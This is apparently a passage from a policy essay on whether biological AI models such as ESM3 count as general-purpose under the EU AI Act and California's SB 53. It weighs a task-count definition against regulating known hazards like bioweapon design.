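A weaker argument of theirs is that if a model that sings lyrics is not general-purpose, a model with no human language plainly cannot be. But the Commission excludes the music model because its set of tasks is narrow, even though it uses language. A model without language could still qualify by doing a wide enough range of tasks, which is the point in dispute.

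Epoch AI, a research organisation, classifies ESM3 as general-purpose in its database of 1,196 AI models in biology. The same category includes frontier language models and Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute. Other categories include "protein engineering" and "viral vector design", so the classification supports the view that ESM3 is broad for a biological model. It is little evidence of whether ESM3 meets the AI Act's test, which requires comparing it with models for every subject.

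### The case for leaving biological models out

Much of the Act's general-purpose chapter fits ESM3 badly. The Commission justifies the copyright duties on the grounds that general-purpose models are often trained on vast amounts of text, images and video, which may include copyrighted work. ESM3 was trained mostly on protein databases. The documentation duties exist because a general-purpose model can end up in many kinds of products, whose makers need to know its limits. Companies that use ESM3 need this information too, but most of them will be working on proteins and may know the field well.

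Including ESM3 for its range within biology would also make it hard to exclude other specialised models. Qureshi and colleagues suggest a "domain-generality test" for models that do a wide range of distinct tasks within one specialised field. GraphCast might pass if its 227 variables counted as distinct tasks, and AlphaFold 3 might pass if its 16 combinations of molecules did. The Commission would then have to decide how finely to divide tasks in every science, although it has tried to give providers a test that is simple to check.

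This also burdens research. Universities produce most publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, and many have less money for lawyers than OpenAI or Google. Hopkins replies that the Act exempts some research and reserves its strictest duties for the most powerful models. Her reply is reasonable for academic work, but she also notes that the exemption covers only models developed solely for scientific research.

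The size of the danger is disputed too. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Peppin and colleagues consider today's biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk, but they also cite researchers who expect a significant effect. Qureshi and colleagues call their own ratings of ESM3 subjective and say that nobody has validated them by measurement. As a precaution, the developers removed data about viruses from the small model's training set, according to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. This helps, but Epoch AI warns that people who can download a model may be able to restore a missing ability with further training.

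On the other side, Qureshi and colleagues note that the Act mentions biological sequences in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, and biological weapons in Recital 110. Legislators therefore seem to have had biological dangers in mind. But the Commission can apply Annex XIII only to general-purpose models, and a language model that handles biological sequences would fit the annex without any change to the definition.

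The case for exclusion is stronger under the current guidelines. The concern about dangerous biological models is serious, but it depends on what they could help someone do, not on how many protein tasks they can perform.

### California's law and an exemption for narrow AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, contains a similar phrase. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained using more than $10^{26}$ operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

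"Distinctive" probably means no more than "distinct", since Recitals 98 and 99 of the EU's Act also use "distinctive". "Adaptable" makes a bigger difference, because the EU definition depends on what a model can competently do, whereas California's depends on what developers could adapt it to do. Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora for four kinds of forecast, and all four would count under the Californian wording even before the fine-tuning.

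In practice, the compute threshold leaves few cases that depend on the phrase about tasks. The largest ESM3 would need about 93 times as much training compute to reach the threshold. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs for biological models are about a hundredth the size of those for frontier AI. As long as that gap remains, developers of biological models do not need to know how many tasks their models would be counted as performing under SB 53.

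The task count would matter much more under the AGI ban proposed in the essay *Keep the Future Human* than under the EU's Act. The Act places extra duties on a provider whose model counts as general, while the ban would stop the developer from building the model. ESM3 would probably fall under the essay's exemption for a "family of tasks", since all its tasks concern proteins. A code model might too, since all its tasks concern programs, even if it could write the software for a more general AI.

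The essay mainly targets AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, rather than generality alone. This gives developers more reason to seek a narrow classification, because a company with a highly capable and autonomous model could avoid the ban by showing that the model stays within one family of tasks.

### Regulating by hazard

A regulator worried about biological weapons does not need to know how many other things a model can do. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They propose letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's list of goods with both civilian and military uses that need an export licence.

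The number of steps in an attack, like the number of tasks, depends on who divides it up, but the overall risk need not. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If a model doubles the chance at one step, it doubles the overall chance, no matter how many steps someone divides the rest of the attack into.

But hazard is harder to measure than training compute. Epoch AI found that developers had reported tests of dangerous abilities for only 2.3% of the models in its database, and most of those were frontier language models. Training compute is a poor substitute because, in Epoch AI's view, progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data, so a small model with the right data could be more dangerous than a large one.

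Generality still matters for unforeseen dangers. A regulator can list the main ways to misuse a protein model, but people can ask a language model for help with almost anything, including crimes the regulator hasn't listed. It therefore makes sense to require broad testing of a language model before anyone has identified a particular hazard. The Commission's rough test may be good enough for this, because it covers large language models without requiring an exact count of their tasks.

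The EU could combine the two approaches by keeping its general-purpose category for documentation and unforeseen dangers, and allowing the Commission to designate any model that poses a serious known hazard. This would require amending the Act, which Qureshi and colleagues expect to take a long time. In the meantime, they prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "distinct tasks" and revise its guidelines. Once the Act is amended, the Commission could assess whether ESM3 helps people design pathogens without first deciding whether predicting a protein's structure and designing its sequence are one task or two.
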